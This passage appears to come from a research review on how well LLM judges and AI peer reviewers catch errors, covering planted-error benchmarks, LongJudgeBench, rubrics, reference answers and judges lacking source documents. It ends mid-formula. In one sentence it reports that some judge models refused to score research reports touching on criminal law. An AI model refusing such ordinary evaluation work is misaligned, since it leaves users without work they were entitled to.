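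With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. But Pixtral-Large, when it had only the text, caught 67% of obviously invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. A reader can see that kind of error in one sentence, but has to compare two parts of the paper to see a reversed trend.

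### Why a found error may not cost any points

A judge asked to find errors can infer that there are probably some to find, and it can make several guesses with little penalty for wrong ones. To give a score, it has to look for errors without that hint, then decide which of its suspicions are right and how much they matter.

Suppose a judge raises a serious objection to a share $p_{\text{faulty}}$ of faulty papers and a share $p_{\text{sound}}$ of sound ones, and deducts $w$ points each time. The average score gap between sound and faulty papers is then

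$$\text{gap} = (p_{\text{faulty}} - p_{\text{sound}}) \times w.$$

FLAWS measures only how often a model finds an error in a faulty paper. GPT-5 typically returned nine suspect passages per paper. If it did the same for undamaged papers, its list could include the real error in every faulty paper, yet a reader couldn't use the lists to tell which papers were faulty. Both shares in the formula would equal 1, and the gap would be zero. FLAWS contains no undamaged papers, so it can't show whether this happens.

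The deduction $w$ can also be close to zero. Alharbi had the same two models score 165 unaltered submissions that human reviewers had rated as clear rejections, borderline cases or clear acceptances. Given only the text, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group. The human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8, although some of that spread is automatic because Alharbi used the human scores to form the groups. A judge that gives almost every paper a 7 can criticize a paper sharply without visibly lowering its score.

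Showing Qwen the papers' figures as well raised the scores it gave by 0.5 to 0.9 points and lowered its error detection rate under the ordinary prompt from 11% to 6%. The papers were no more rigorous, since the figures had always been part of them.

LLM reviewers don't always produce such flat scores. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that reads a paper in three passes, first for an outline, then for detail and weaknesses, and finally to write the review. When GPT-4.1 estimated scores from the text of these reviews alone, its estimates correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.43 to 0.59, depending on the conference. This shows that the system's judgements can vary with a paper's overall quality, but not that it catches errors.

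### When nobody mentions errors

The October 2026 study by Teo and colleagues also includes a test that falls between the two designs. The systems received an ordinary request for a review, and a planted error counted as detected if the review mentioned it. The benchmark contains 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers. To grade each contradiction's importance, Teo and colleagues used a model to map the paper's claims and evidence, then counted the steps from the altered statement to the nearest main claim.

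With four reviews per paper, the three-pass system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best existing system. Detection fell as the altered statement got further from a main claim. Some of the system's lead over its rivals came from the underlying model. It used Claude Sonnet 4 while they used OpenAI models, and one rival improved considerably when given the same Claude model.

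This benchmark does not fully hold style constant. In a sample of 50 planted contradictions, human raters found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, so a reviewer could have noticed the awkward transition before the contradiction.

On Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn papers, where the errors were real, the same system identified the stated error in only 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% when a similar complaint also counted. The other systems identified it in 2.4% to 9.0% of cases. Part of the drop may be due to subject matter, since most of these papers are in mathematics and physics and the systems were designed for machine-learning conferences.

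### Newer models find much more

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a similar test on models from 2026. Their November study planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and covered mathematics, numbers, citations and "general issues", which include contradictions between a paper's abstract and its body. Each damaged copy contained four errors. The plain prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt had 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

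| Model | Plain prompt, astrophysics | Plain prompt, machine learning | Detailed prompt, astrophysics | Detailed prompt, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 63.9% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 11.1% | 37.3% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.5 mentioned about 60% of the errors without being told there were any. On general issues, the category closest to Dycke and Gurevych's edits, it caught 67% in astrophysics and 69% in machine learning. The null result from 2025 therefore does not reliably indicate what the best LLM reviewers now notice.

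That finding may still apply to weaker judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro found barely a tenth of the errors with the plain prompt, though it found 51% of those in the machine-learning papers with the detailed prompt. OpenReviewer, the trained reviewer that never scored the better idea higher in SciStyleBench, found less than 2% of the errors in either field.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had the models review undamaged copies. According to a panel of models and automatic checks, fewer than 10% of the objections from most systems were clearly false, so the gains did not come from objecting indiscriminately.

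But with the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 also raised 131 objections to the 15 undamaged machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and the checks found only 12 of the objections clearly false. A planted error may therefore add just one more objection to a long list. Whether it lowers the score depends on whether the model treats it as more serious than the others, and the study did not measure scores.

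Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found similar detection rates in psychology. The study planted 100 errors in ten papers. Current models caught the first set so easily that Litvak had to make harder errors, partly by deleting information. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the final 100. It made 512 comments in total, and nobody checked how many of its other comments were right.

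Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the data. Such a deletion leaves the prose as smooth as before and adds no false statement. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to know what a rigorous paper should contain.

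In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, a June 2026 study covering eight subject areas, the best set-up found 71.6% of planted errors, according to Litvak. In the paper's manual check of 40 sampled errors, 33 were judged valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. Some apparent misses in such benchmarks may therefore be harmless edits that the system was right not to flag.

One fluent but unsound paper did get a low score. For *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a blogger had Claude Opus 4.6 write a polished but absurd paper that claimed to recover how proteins fold from data on gene activity. In a fresh session, the same model reviewed the paper for a conference and gave it 2 out of 10. It rejected the biological premise, found the theorem invalid and noted that the studies cited as confirmation did not confirm anything. This is only one paper, its faults were flagrant,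 and there was no sound version to compare it with.

### Errors in the experts' own solutions

The strongest evidence of what current models can do comes from solving problems rather than judging. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a checkable answer. In October 2026 they reported that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's Codex agent and web access, had solved 49.

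They had at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. With these corrected, the model's answer was right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes the same pattern in established physics benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases that its experts audited, and in many cases the model was right and the reference solution was wrong.

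GPT-6 Astra solved the problems independently, and people investigated when its answers disagreed with the physicists'. The result shows that a current model can have the knowledge and reasoning needed to expose an expert's mistake, which makes lack of ability a weaker explanation for the errors that the best judges miss. It doesn't show that the model would have noticed the same mistake while reading a well-written solution. In 2023, GPT-4 solved the fruit-price puzzle correctly on its own but still accepted two wrong answers to it as a judge.

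A direct test would give GPT-6 Astra the flawed solutions alongside the corrected ones and ask it to score each. Unlike any of these studies, the test would combine a recent model, real expert errors and a matched sound version.

### What human reviewers miss

A detection rate of 12% or 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the same errors people would catch. None of the planted-error studies described here tested human reviewers under the same conditions. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance, but don't give a rate.

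Indirect evidence suggests that the task is hard for people too. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators saw each edit highlighted, with a map of the paper's logic beside it, and still agreed only slightly better than chance on whether the edit damaged the paper. A reviewer with neither aid would have a harder job. The physicists in TheoPhysEval were specialists checking their own work, and their errors remained until a model produced a different answer.

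Like the models, people also seem to have difficulty doing everything at once. Xi and colleagues cite research in which reviewers judged each criterion less well when they assessed several together. They connect this with an early study from 2023, in which Liu and Shah planted errors in 13 short papers. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically to look for them.

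## Long documents, and what rubrics and reference answers add

Most tests of LLM judges use short answers. Those in MT-Bench average 194 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or about 150 English words. A research report can be fifty times longer, and the judge also has to check that distant sections are consistent. Ten claims form 45 pairs that could conflict, but 500 claims form 124,750, and two contradictory claims may be thirty pages apart. Alharbi's judges failed at this kind of comparison, catching no reversed trends when given an ordinary prompt.

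A judge must also consider coverage, which means noticing what a report leaves out, and depth on the reader's question. A report can have coverage without depth if it mentions every related topic but says almost nothing about the question itself.

### LongJudgeBench

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long documents. Its June 2026 benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 instances from six datasets in English and Chinese, with texts that average about 9,250 tokens. People supplied the correct verdicts as scores, rankings, preferences or right-or-wrong labels.

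Seven models served as judges, one of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of eight configurations. Each configuration judged texts unaided, with a rubric, with a reference answer, and with both. Accuracy is mostly the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same text as people do. If the judge scores texts one at a time, the text with the higher score counts as its pick.

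Average accuracy was 0.533 unaided, 0.557 with a rubric, 0.587 with a reference and 0.579 with both. The creative-writing dataset has no references, so it counts towards only the first two averages. Without it, the unaided average is 0.526. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.674.

Chen, Dong and colleagues compare these figures with a random baseline of 0.5, but that baseline is only approximate because a verdict can also be a tie. A judge that gives two reports an 8 has declared a tie, which counts as wrong unless people tied them too. If people tie a share $h$ of pairs, and a judge ties a share $t$ at random and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is

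$$ht + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)(1-t).$$

When people never tie and the judge ties 30% of pairs, guessing on the rest gives an accuracy of 0.35, so a judge can score below 0.5 and still do better than chance. On RealDeepResearch, one of the two sets of research reports, unaided accuracy averaged 0.418, yet the rankings from all eight configurations correlated positively with people's, at 0.18 to 0.35. Ties probably explain much of the low accuracy. Failed calls also count as wrong, and some models refused to score reports that touched on criminal law.

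In the datasets that show the judge two texts side by side, each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first text gets exactly half of the untied pairs right. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 79% of pairs, and its accuracy was 0.51.

### Where each aid helped

The overall averages hide large differences between tasks. The table averages the eight configurations.

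| Task | Unaided | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.703 |
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.421 | 0.466 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.609 | 0.487 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.543 | 0.534 |
| Creative writing | 0.577 | 0.578 | – | – |
| Correctness of a final answer | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.817 | 0.784 |
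| Insight in medical reviews | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

References helped most on the task where the judge had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the right answer. With a reference, the judge can compare two answers instead of solving the problem itself. It doesn't have to follow the argument, so a response that reaches the right answer through invalid steps would pass. This task also accounts for most of the overall benefit of references. Across the tasks other than this one and creative writing, average accuracy is 0.522 unaided, 0.541 with a reference and 0.555 with a rubric.

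Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where three experts had scored each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. With the rubric, all eight configurations scored between 0.69 and 0.72, including GPT-4o-mini, which had scored only 0.38 without it. This small model from 2024 most likely caught up with much newer ones because the rubric showed every judge which qualities the experts had scored. Combining several scores may also produce fewer ties, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the average rank correlation also rose, from 0.37 to 0.49.

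The gain has limited relevance to rigour because the four qualities include readability but neither factual accuracy nor validity. The surveys are more relevant because experts ranked structure separately from content, which covered factual accuracy, coverage and depth. On the surveys, the rubric improved agreement on structure but reduced it on content. With only 41 topics, the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign that the rubric helped with content, where rigour mattered more.

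Adding both a rubric and a reference answer lowered accuracy on survey structure below the level reached with neither. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, even without a reference, and LongJudgeBench counts a prompt that exceeds a model's limit as an error. Some of the drop may therefore come from prompts that were too long rather than from poor judgement.

References helped more in *RAVEL* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, which removed parts of the judge's prompt one at a time. When the judge compared two texts written from scratch, a high-quality example of the finished text raised its agreement with human preferences by 36 percentage points, compared with 11 to 13.5 points for the rubric and the list of desired traits.

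But a reference gives only one acceptable answer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading law exams, points out that a legal question may have several defensible answers and that no study has tested whether LLM graders give credit for the alternatives. Nor has any study tested how they handle follow-on errors, where a student makes one mistake and then reasons correctly from it. A judge that compares each step with the reference may deduct points repeatedly for the same mistake. A reference summary can also make judgments worse when the judge already has the source text.

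### Broad coverage of the wrong question

In one LongJudgeBench case, a user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst in Gaussian, a quantum chemistry program. But the molecule's orientation was uncertain, so it was unclear which way the field should point. The resulting report, roughly 12,000 tokens long, covered Gaussian's commands for electric fields, another simulation program and other general topics, but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

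Another user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method of sending data that Anthropic had recently released. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described a different Anthropic streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and scored the report 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. Rereading the question could have revealed the fault in the chemistry case, but finding this one also required knowing that the two similar-sounding technologies differ.

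Chen, Dong and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often such failures happen. General leniency could also explain part of the gap.

Length alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested its effect by sorting each dataset into four groups by length and measuring the unaided accuracy of four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and the final-answer task. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts. Longer documents may also answer harder questions, so even the declines may not be due to length.

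### From prose criteria to typed records

A rubric can constrain a judge loosely or tightly. The loosest kind is a few sentences describing what to value, which the judge reads before giving one score. It may consider each criterion or none, and the score won't reveal which. A checklist is tighter. The judge returns a separate verdict $j_k$ on each criterion, say 1 for met and 0 for not met, and a program combines them with fixed weights:

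$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The judge can no longer skip a criterion or choose its weight, but its general impression of the text can still affect each verdict.

A rubric can be general ("Is the argument sound?") or specific to the task ("Does the answer apply the ten-day deadline?"). Nagl concludes that task-specific rubrics do more than anything else to bring LLM judges closer to human graders, though studies rarely report how well the human graders agreed among themselves. They may not agree well. On a German mock exam that 15 or 16 people marked, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

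SAGE, a system for reviewing grant applications, goes further and makes the judge fill in a record for each check. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how they divided one funder's rubric into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 aspects. An aspect is a single check, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities. The September 2026 system works in four steps:

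1. A program collects the parts of the application that bear on a subcriterion, following a fixed map. If an attachment is missing, the prompt says so.
2. The model fills in a record for each aspect, with fields for the evidence, score, confidence, strengths, weaknesses, rationale and recommendation.
3. A program checks that the required fields are present, then combines the scores with fixed weights.
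4. A human reviewer confirms, disputes or edits the result.

In a made-up budget check from the paper, the recorded evidence is that the application lists staff and material costs but doesn't justify the cost per unit, the judgement is "partially supported", and the recommendation is to ask for the missing explanation. A reviewer who disagrees can see which step to correct, whereas with a single score and a fluent paragraph of praise they would have to redo the review.

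Varapaev and colleagues compared SAGE with 105 reviews that experts had written for 35 applications before the system ran. Agreement between SAGE and the experts was 0.29 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.49), measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. SAGE's scores were also 0.57 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale.

In a second round, kappa rose to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for a simpler system that judged each of the eight criteria in one prompt. But the reviewers in this round had read SAGE's draft before scoring, and not the simpler system's output. Reading the draft may have moved their scores closer to SAGE's, so 0.29 is the better guide to how well SAGE agrees with independent experts.

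A second model then compared 1,584 claims in SAGE's drafts with the reviewers' comments. The comments confirmed 51.2% of the claims, disputed 18.6% and didn't address the rest. Some disputed claims relied on documents that weren't in the selected material, and others gave an applicant's intentions more weight than the evidence justified. Yet all 2,974 of SAGE's requests had produced correctly formatted records. A required evidence field makes an unsupported claim easier to find, but the model can still fill it with poor evidence. No one tested whether rewriting an application in better prose would raise its SAGE score.

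### When the judge misapplies a criterion

In the earlier formula for the score gap between sound and faulty papers, $(p_{\text{faulty}} - p_{\text{sound}}) \times w$, a rubric can set $w$, the number of points deducted for an error. If "the conclusions follow from the results" is one of ten equally weighted lines, a fatal error of logic can lower the score by at most a tenth of the total points, and the rubric's author can raise that weight. But the rubric doesn't control the two shares, $p_{\text{faulty}}$ and $p_{\text{sound}}$, which depend on whether the judge recognises the error when it reaches that line.

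In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this step directly by showing judges an instruction, a response and one criterion, and asking whether the response met it. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easier items but 56% on the hard ones, barely above chance. On the hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than GPT-4o, while GPT-5.1 reached 72% and Gemini 3 Pro 83%. Four other judge models had repeatedly disagreed on the hard items, so these scores overstate how often judges misapply an ordinary criterion. The answer key is also imperfect, since models produced it and human annotators agreed with it on only 85% of a sample.

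LLM judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they went through a whole checklist at once, and asking them for reasoning also helped. Assessing criteria separately may help because it avoids what *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference, in which the verdict on one criterion depends on which others the judge assesses with it.

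The clearest example of a misapplied rubric comes from a Polish legal exam. The National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and its candidates must write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models, including the small Polish model Bielik, take the 2025 exam. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments. GPT-4o's prompt contained the correct legal analysis and a rubric based on the committee's criteria.

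| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance (of 90), committee | Substance, GPT-4o | Language (of 10), committee | Language, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. GPT-4o's language scores for the two stronger texts were within a point of the committee's, but it gave all three texts at least 50 points more than the committee did for substance. The widest gap was on legal provisions, worth 30 points. The committee gave every text zero because the texts cited articles that were irrelevant, misapplied or nonexistent, while GPT-4o gave every text 28. The criterion was explicit and its weight $w$ was large, so the problem was that GPT-4o applied it incorrectly.

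The committee also said that the texts looked professional at first, and that the faults in the reasoning became clear only on closer reading. Its members knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made them harsher, but that can't easily explain why their scores for the best and worst texts differed by 29 points while GPT-4o's differed by five. This is one case with three texts and a judge model from 2024. The answer key could list the right provisions but not every wrong one that a text might cite, so exposing an invented article requires checking that claim against the statute.

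Later studies with narrower criteria found much better agreement between models and experts. In *LexRubric* (2026), which has a separate rubric for each legal task, the judge Qwen3.6-27B agreed with legal experts on 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), models and financial analysts agreed on 85% of 4,052 items about long financial reports, and the analysts agreed with each other on 81%. Newer models surely explain part of the difference from the Polish exam, but a specific item also leaves less to interpretation than a 30-point scale for the use of law.

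How well a judge agrees with people also depends on how many verdicts it can choose from. *DRBench Pro* (2026) checked three judges against 3,695 human-reviewed verdicts on research reports. All three agreed with people better when they could only mark a criterion as met or not met than when they had three options. Some of that improvement is automatic, because fewer options leave fewer ways to disagree.

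Clarifying a rubric may not bring LLM judges closer to human ratings. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), it made judges agree more with one another but no more with humans. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern when judges used identical rubrics to score seven sets of texts that people had rated on graded scales. On learner essays, for instance, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels.

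A November 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that rigour remains the hardest quality to score. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several LLM judges rate 72 research ideas on six dimensions. The average correlation was 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra's scores and the experts', and 0.57 between the experts' own scores. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every dimension except soundness, where the experts also agreed least. Even a perfect judge's soundness scores might therefore correlate only weakly with any one expert's.

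### When people's preferences are the yardstick

Human ratings can also combine style and substance in one number. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. For each speech, 15 people had rated from 1 to 5 how well it worked as an opening speech for its side. The study gave 23 models the same question, with no rubric. The stronger judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-generated speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches from GPT-2 (2019) about 1.5 on average, almost two points lower than the human raters did. GPT-4o scored too high on the Polish exam, so no fixed correction for leniency would suit both.

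Five of the best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so we don't know whether they would agree. GPT-4.1's speeches were also better presented, with tidy paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary, whereas the debaters' speeches were transcripts of recordings. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may explain part of the preference. A fairer test would first put both sets of arguments into the same written form.

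Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, examined what drives people's choices between long answers. From public sources they assembled 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of answers. On a sample of about 5,000 pairs, they used automatic tools to score each answer on nine rubric features, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a choice from weighted differences:

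$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\,(a_k - b_k),$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two answers' scores on feature $k$, $w_k$ is the feature's weight and $b$ is a constant. The model predicted 68.3% of human choices. GPT-4o, reading the answers themselves, predicted 69.4%, and two other LLM judges predicted about 68%. Adding definitions of the nine features to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy only to 69.8%. The simple model is not wholly independent of LLMs, though, because language models supplied several of the feature scores.

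Coherence had the largest weight, 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality had a weight of 0.05. The weights are an imperfect measure of what people care about, since the features overlap and the factuality tool makes mistakes. Factuality would also have had little effect on the choice if both answers in most pairs were about equally accurate. Even so, a model can predict these preferences nearly as well as GPT-4o does while giving factual accuracy almost no weight.

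## Why the score follows the prose

An LLM judge may give a fluent but flawed argument a high score because it lacks the material that would expose the error. It may instead detect the error, or even mention it, and still give a score that doesn't reflect it. Or it may have learned in training to treat good presentation as a sign of good content. These explanations can all be true at once, but they suggest different remedies: showing the judge the source, getting its assessment from something other than its score, or changing what it is trained on.

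### What the judge never saw

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't allow it to determine the cost. An LLM judge checked this answer three times without seeing the passages and found nothing wrong. The answer reads well and declines to guess, as a careful assistant should when information is missing. When the judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the answer because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

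Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, use this case to illustrate a general argument, which has three premises:

1. Some claims are right or wrong only in relation to a source.
2. The same text can be faithful to one source and contradict another.
3. A judge that sees only the text must return the same verdict in both cases.

Let $a(y, w)$ be whether a text $y$ is acceptable given a source $w$. A judge that computes $J(y)$ from the text alone gives the same verdict whatever the source, so if $a(y, w) \neq a(y, w')$, it is wrong in one of the two cases, however capable it is. In the house example, $w'$ would be a set of passages that really contained no information about cost.

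The third premise is slightly too strong, because a judge can also draw on what it learned in training. If that could make up for a missing source, more capable judges should clearly outperform less capable ones when none of them has the source. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested this in an October 2026 study of seven public datasets. Each judge read the same texts under the same prompt, with and without the source. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

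One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. When LLM judges could not see the document, their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587, not far above chance. When they could, it was 0.775 to 0.795. Seeing the document raised accuracy by about 0.2, while the choice of judge changed it by about 0.02.

Another test used RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which human annotators marked the faulty passages. It scored judges by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Opus scored 0.217 without the source, lower than the 0.336 that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored with it. With the source, Opus scored 0.476, so capability did help once the judge had something to check against.

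The judges without the source were too strict. Their prompt asked them to look for errors, and they flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the source. Missing information therefore explains why a verdict can't depend on rigour, but not why it would depend on fluency instead. A judge that can't tell sound reasoning from unsound may flag everything or approve everything, and the prompt probably has a large influence on which it does.

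### Which material helps

Many evaluation pipelines already have a reference answer for each question, so developers may want to show the judge that answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this with news summaries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and a human-written summary as the reference.

| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
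| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the reference alone did not improve its performance, and adding the reference to the article erased 82% of the article's gain in precision. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so the judge probably flagged correct sentences whose facts were in the article but not in the reference. The reference did help on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the background material, and 0.919 with the correct answer alone.

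Giving the RAGTruth judge the wrong source document made it worse in a way that a developer could easily mistake for progress. With another question's source, it found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but its false alarms also rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It flagged more text overall, and some of those flags happened to match real errors. With the right source, it found 92% of the errors and raised only 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

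Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the material. The judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Removing just these sentences from the source nearly tripled the false alarms. In practice, a pipeline that finds sources still has to locate the right sentences. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms to 2.88 with almost no loss of recall.

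When the source was available, a small model could do the judging instead of a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also built a checker around a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one statement follows from another. The checker links each claim in an answer to the source sentences that support or contradict it, then looks for patterns such as a claim with no support. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms.

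The same checker failed on a different set of summaries. It flagged 96% of those with invented content but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Summaries paraphrase their sources, and the small model tended to flag paraphrases as unsupported.

### Acting on the advice of a judge without the source

A judge's false alarms do more harm when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers after reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's comments, then scored the revisions automatically. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision.

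| Comments received | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Error report from the automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the instruction-following test, the judge without the source saw the response but not the instructions. Its comments led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331 they had already met. When simply asked to revise, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. When the process ran for three rounds on a subset, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

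Hiding the instructions completely is harsher than most real set-ups. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not requirements such as those on format and length, and the share still fell by 8 points. For question answering, the judge saw the question and lacked only the background material, and results fell by 3.7 points, only slightly more than the 3.0 points lost after a bare request to revise. The loss on arithmetic was within the margin of error.

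Seeing the source didn't guarantee useful comments. Informed comments improved results on all three tasks, by 6 to 16 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but with Gemini they clearly helped only on instruction following.

The study's record of predictions is also a reason for some caution. Before their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, most with a numerical bar. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the bar and 50 went in the predicted direction. Cybernetics, the theory of control systems, inspired the study, but most of the quantitative predictions derived from it failed. The team kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written. But the benefit of showing the source held for all three judges, and it doesn't depend on the theory.

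### Errors in plain sight

The first premise of the argument from missing information doesn't apply to internal errors, so the argument can't explain why judges miss them. Most of the logic errors that automatic reviewers overlooked were internal.

Kumar and colleagues found the same boundary. Before scoring the judge, they sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for each one lies. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence lay entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely inside. The pattern is fragile. The rank correlation between location and benefit drops from 0.65 to 0.58 without two sets of translations from English, where the source made the judge worse.

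Even when judges have the evidence to catch an external error, they may not use it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on answers that relied on a clause that was no longer in force. Given both the old and new versions of the document, Qwen2.5-14B raised some objection to 62% of the faulty answers, and a Gemma model to 76%. They gave the right reason, that a newer clause had replaced the old one, in only 33% and 24% of cases. They also flagged many correct answers. The figures for right reasons are rough, since a human checker agreed with the automatic scorer on 35 of 50 replies.

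School mathematics provides a cleaner case, because a judge can have the problem, a correct solution and a marking scheme in one prompt. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models these materials and had them mark 224 exam answers by high-school students. Qwen 3.5 Plus differed from a human expert's mark by at least two points on 26% of the answers, Gemini 3 Pro on 29%, GPT-5.2 on 41% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 49%. A second human marked 50 of the answers and never differed from the expert by as much as two points.

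Karp and colleagues report that when GPT-4o graded the Polish legal exam, it overlooked most of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examining committee listed, even with the correct analysis in its prompt. It was especially generous in grading the flow of the logic. In cases like these, the judge has the evidence, so its errors have another cause.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the score

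A judge might detect an error and still give a high score. For this to explain why bad reasoning can score well, the judge's internal state must contain information about quality, the score must omit some of that information, and the omitted part must concern rigour. There is good evidence for the first condition, decent evidence for the second and little for the third.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, traced how a single error changes a rating inside two small judges, Themis and Prometheus, both of which developers had trained to evaluate text. They took news summaries and inserted one error into each, such as a wrong name, a negation or a spelling mistake. They then ran the judge on the damaged summary while replacing part of its internal activity with the corresponding activity from the clean version. If the rating recovers, that part of the model carries information about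 the error. The size of the effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{damaged}}},$$

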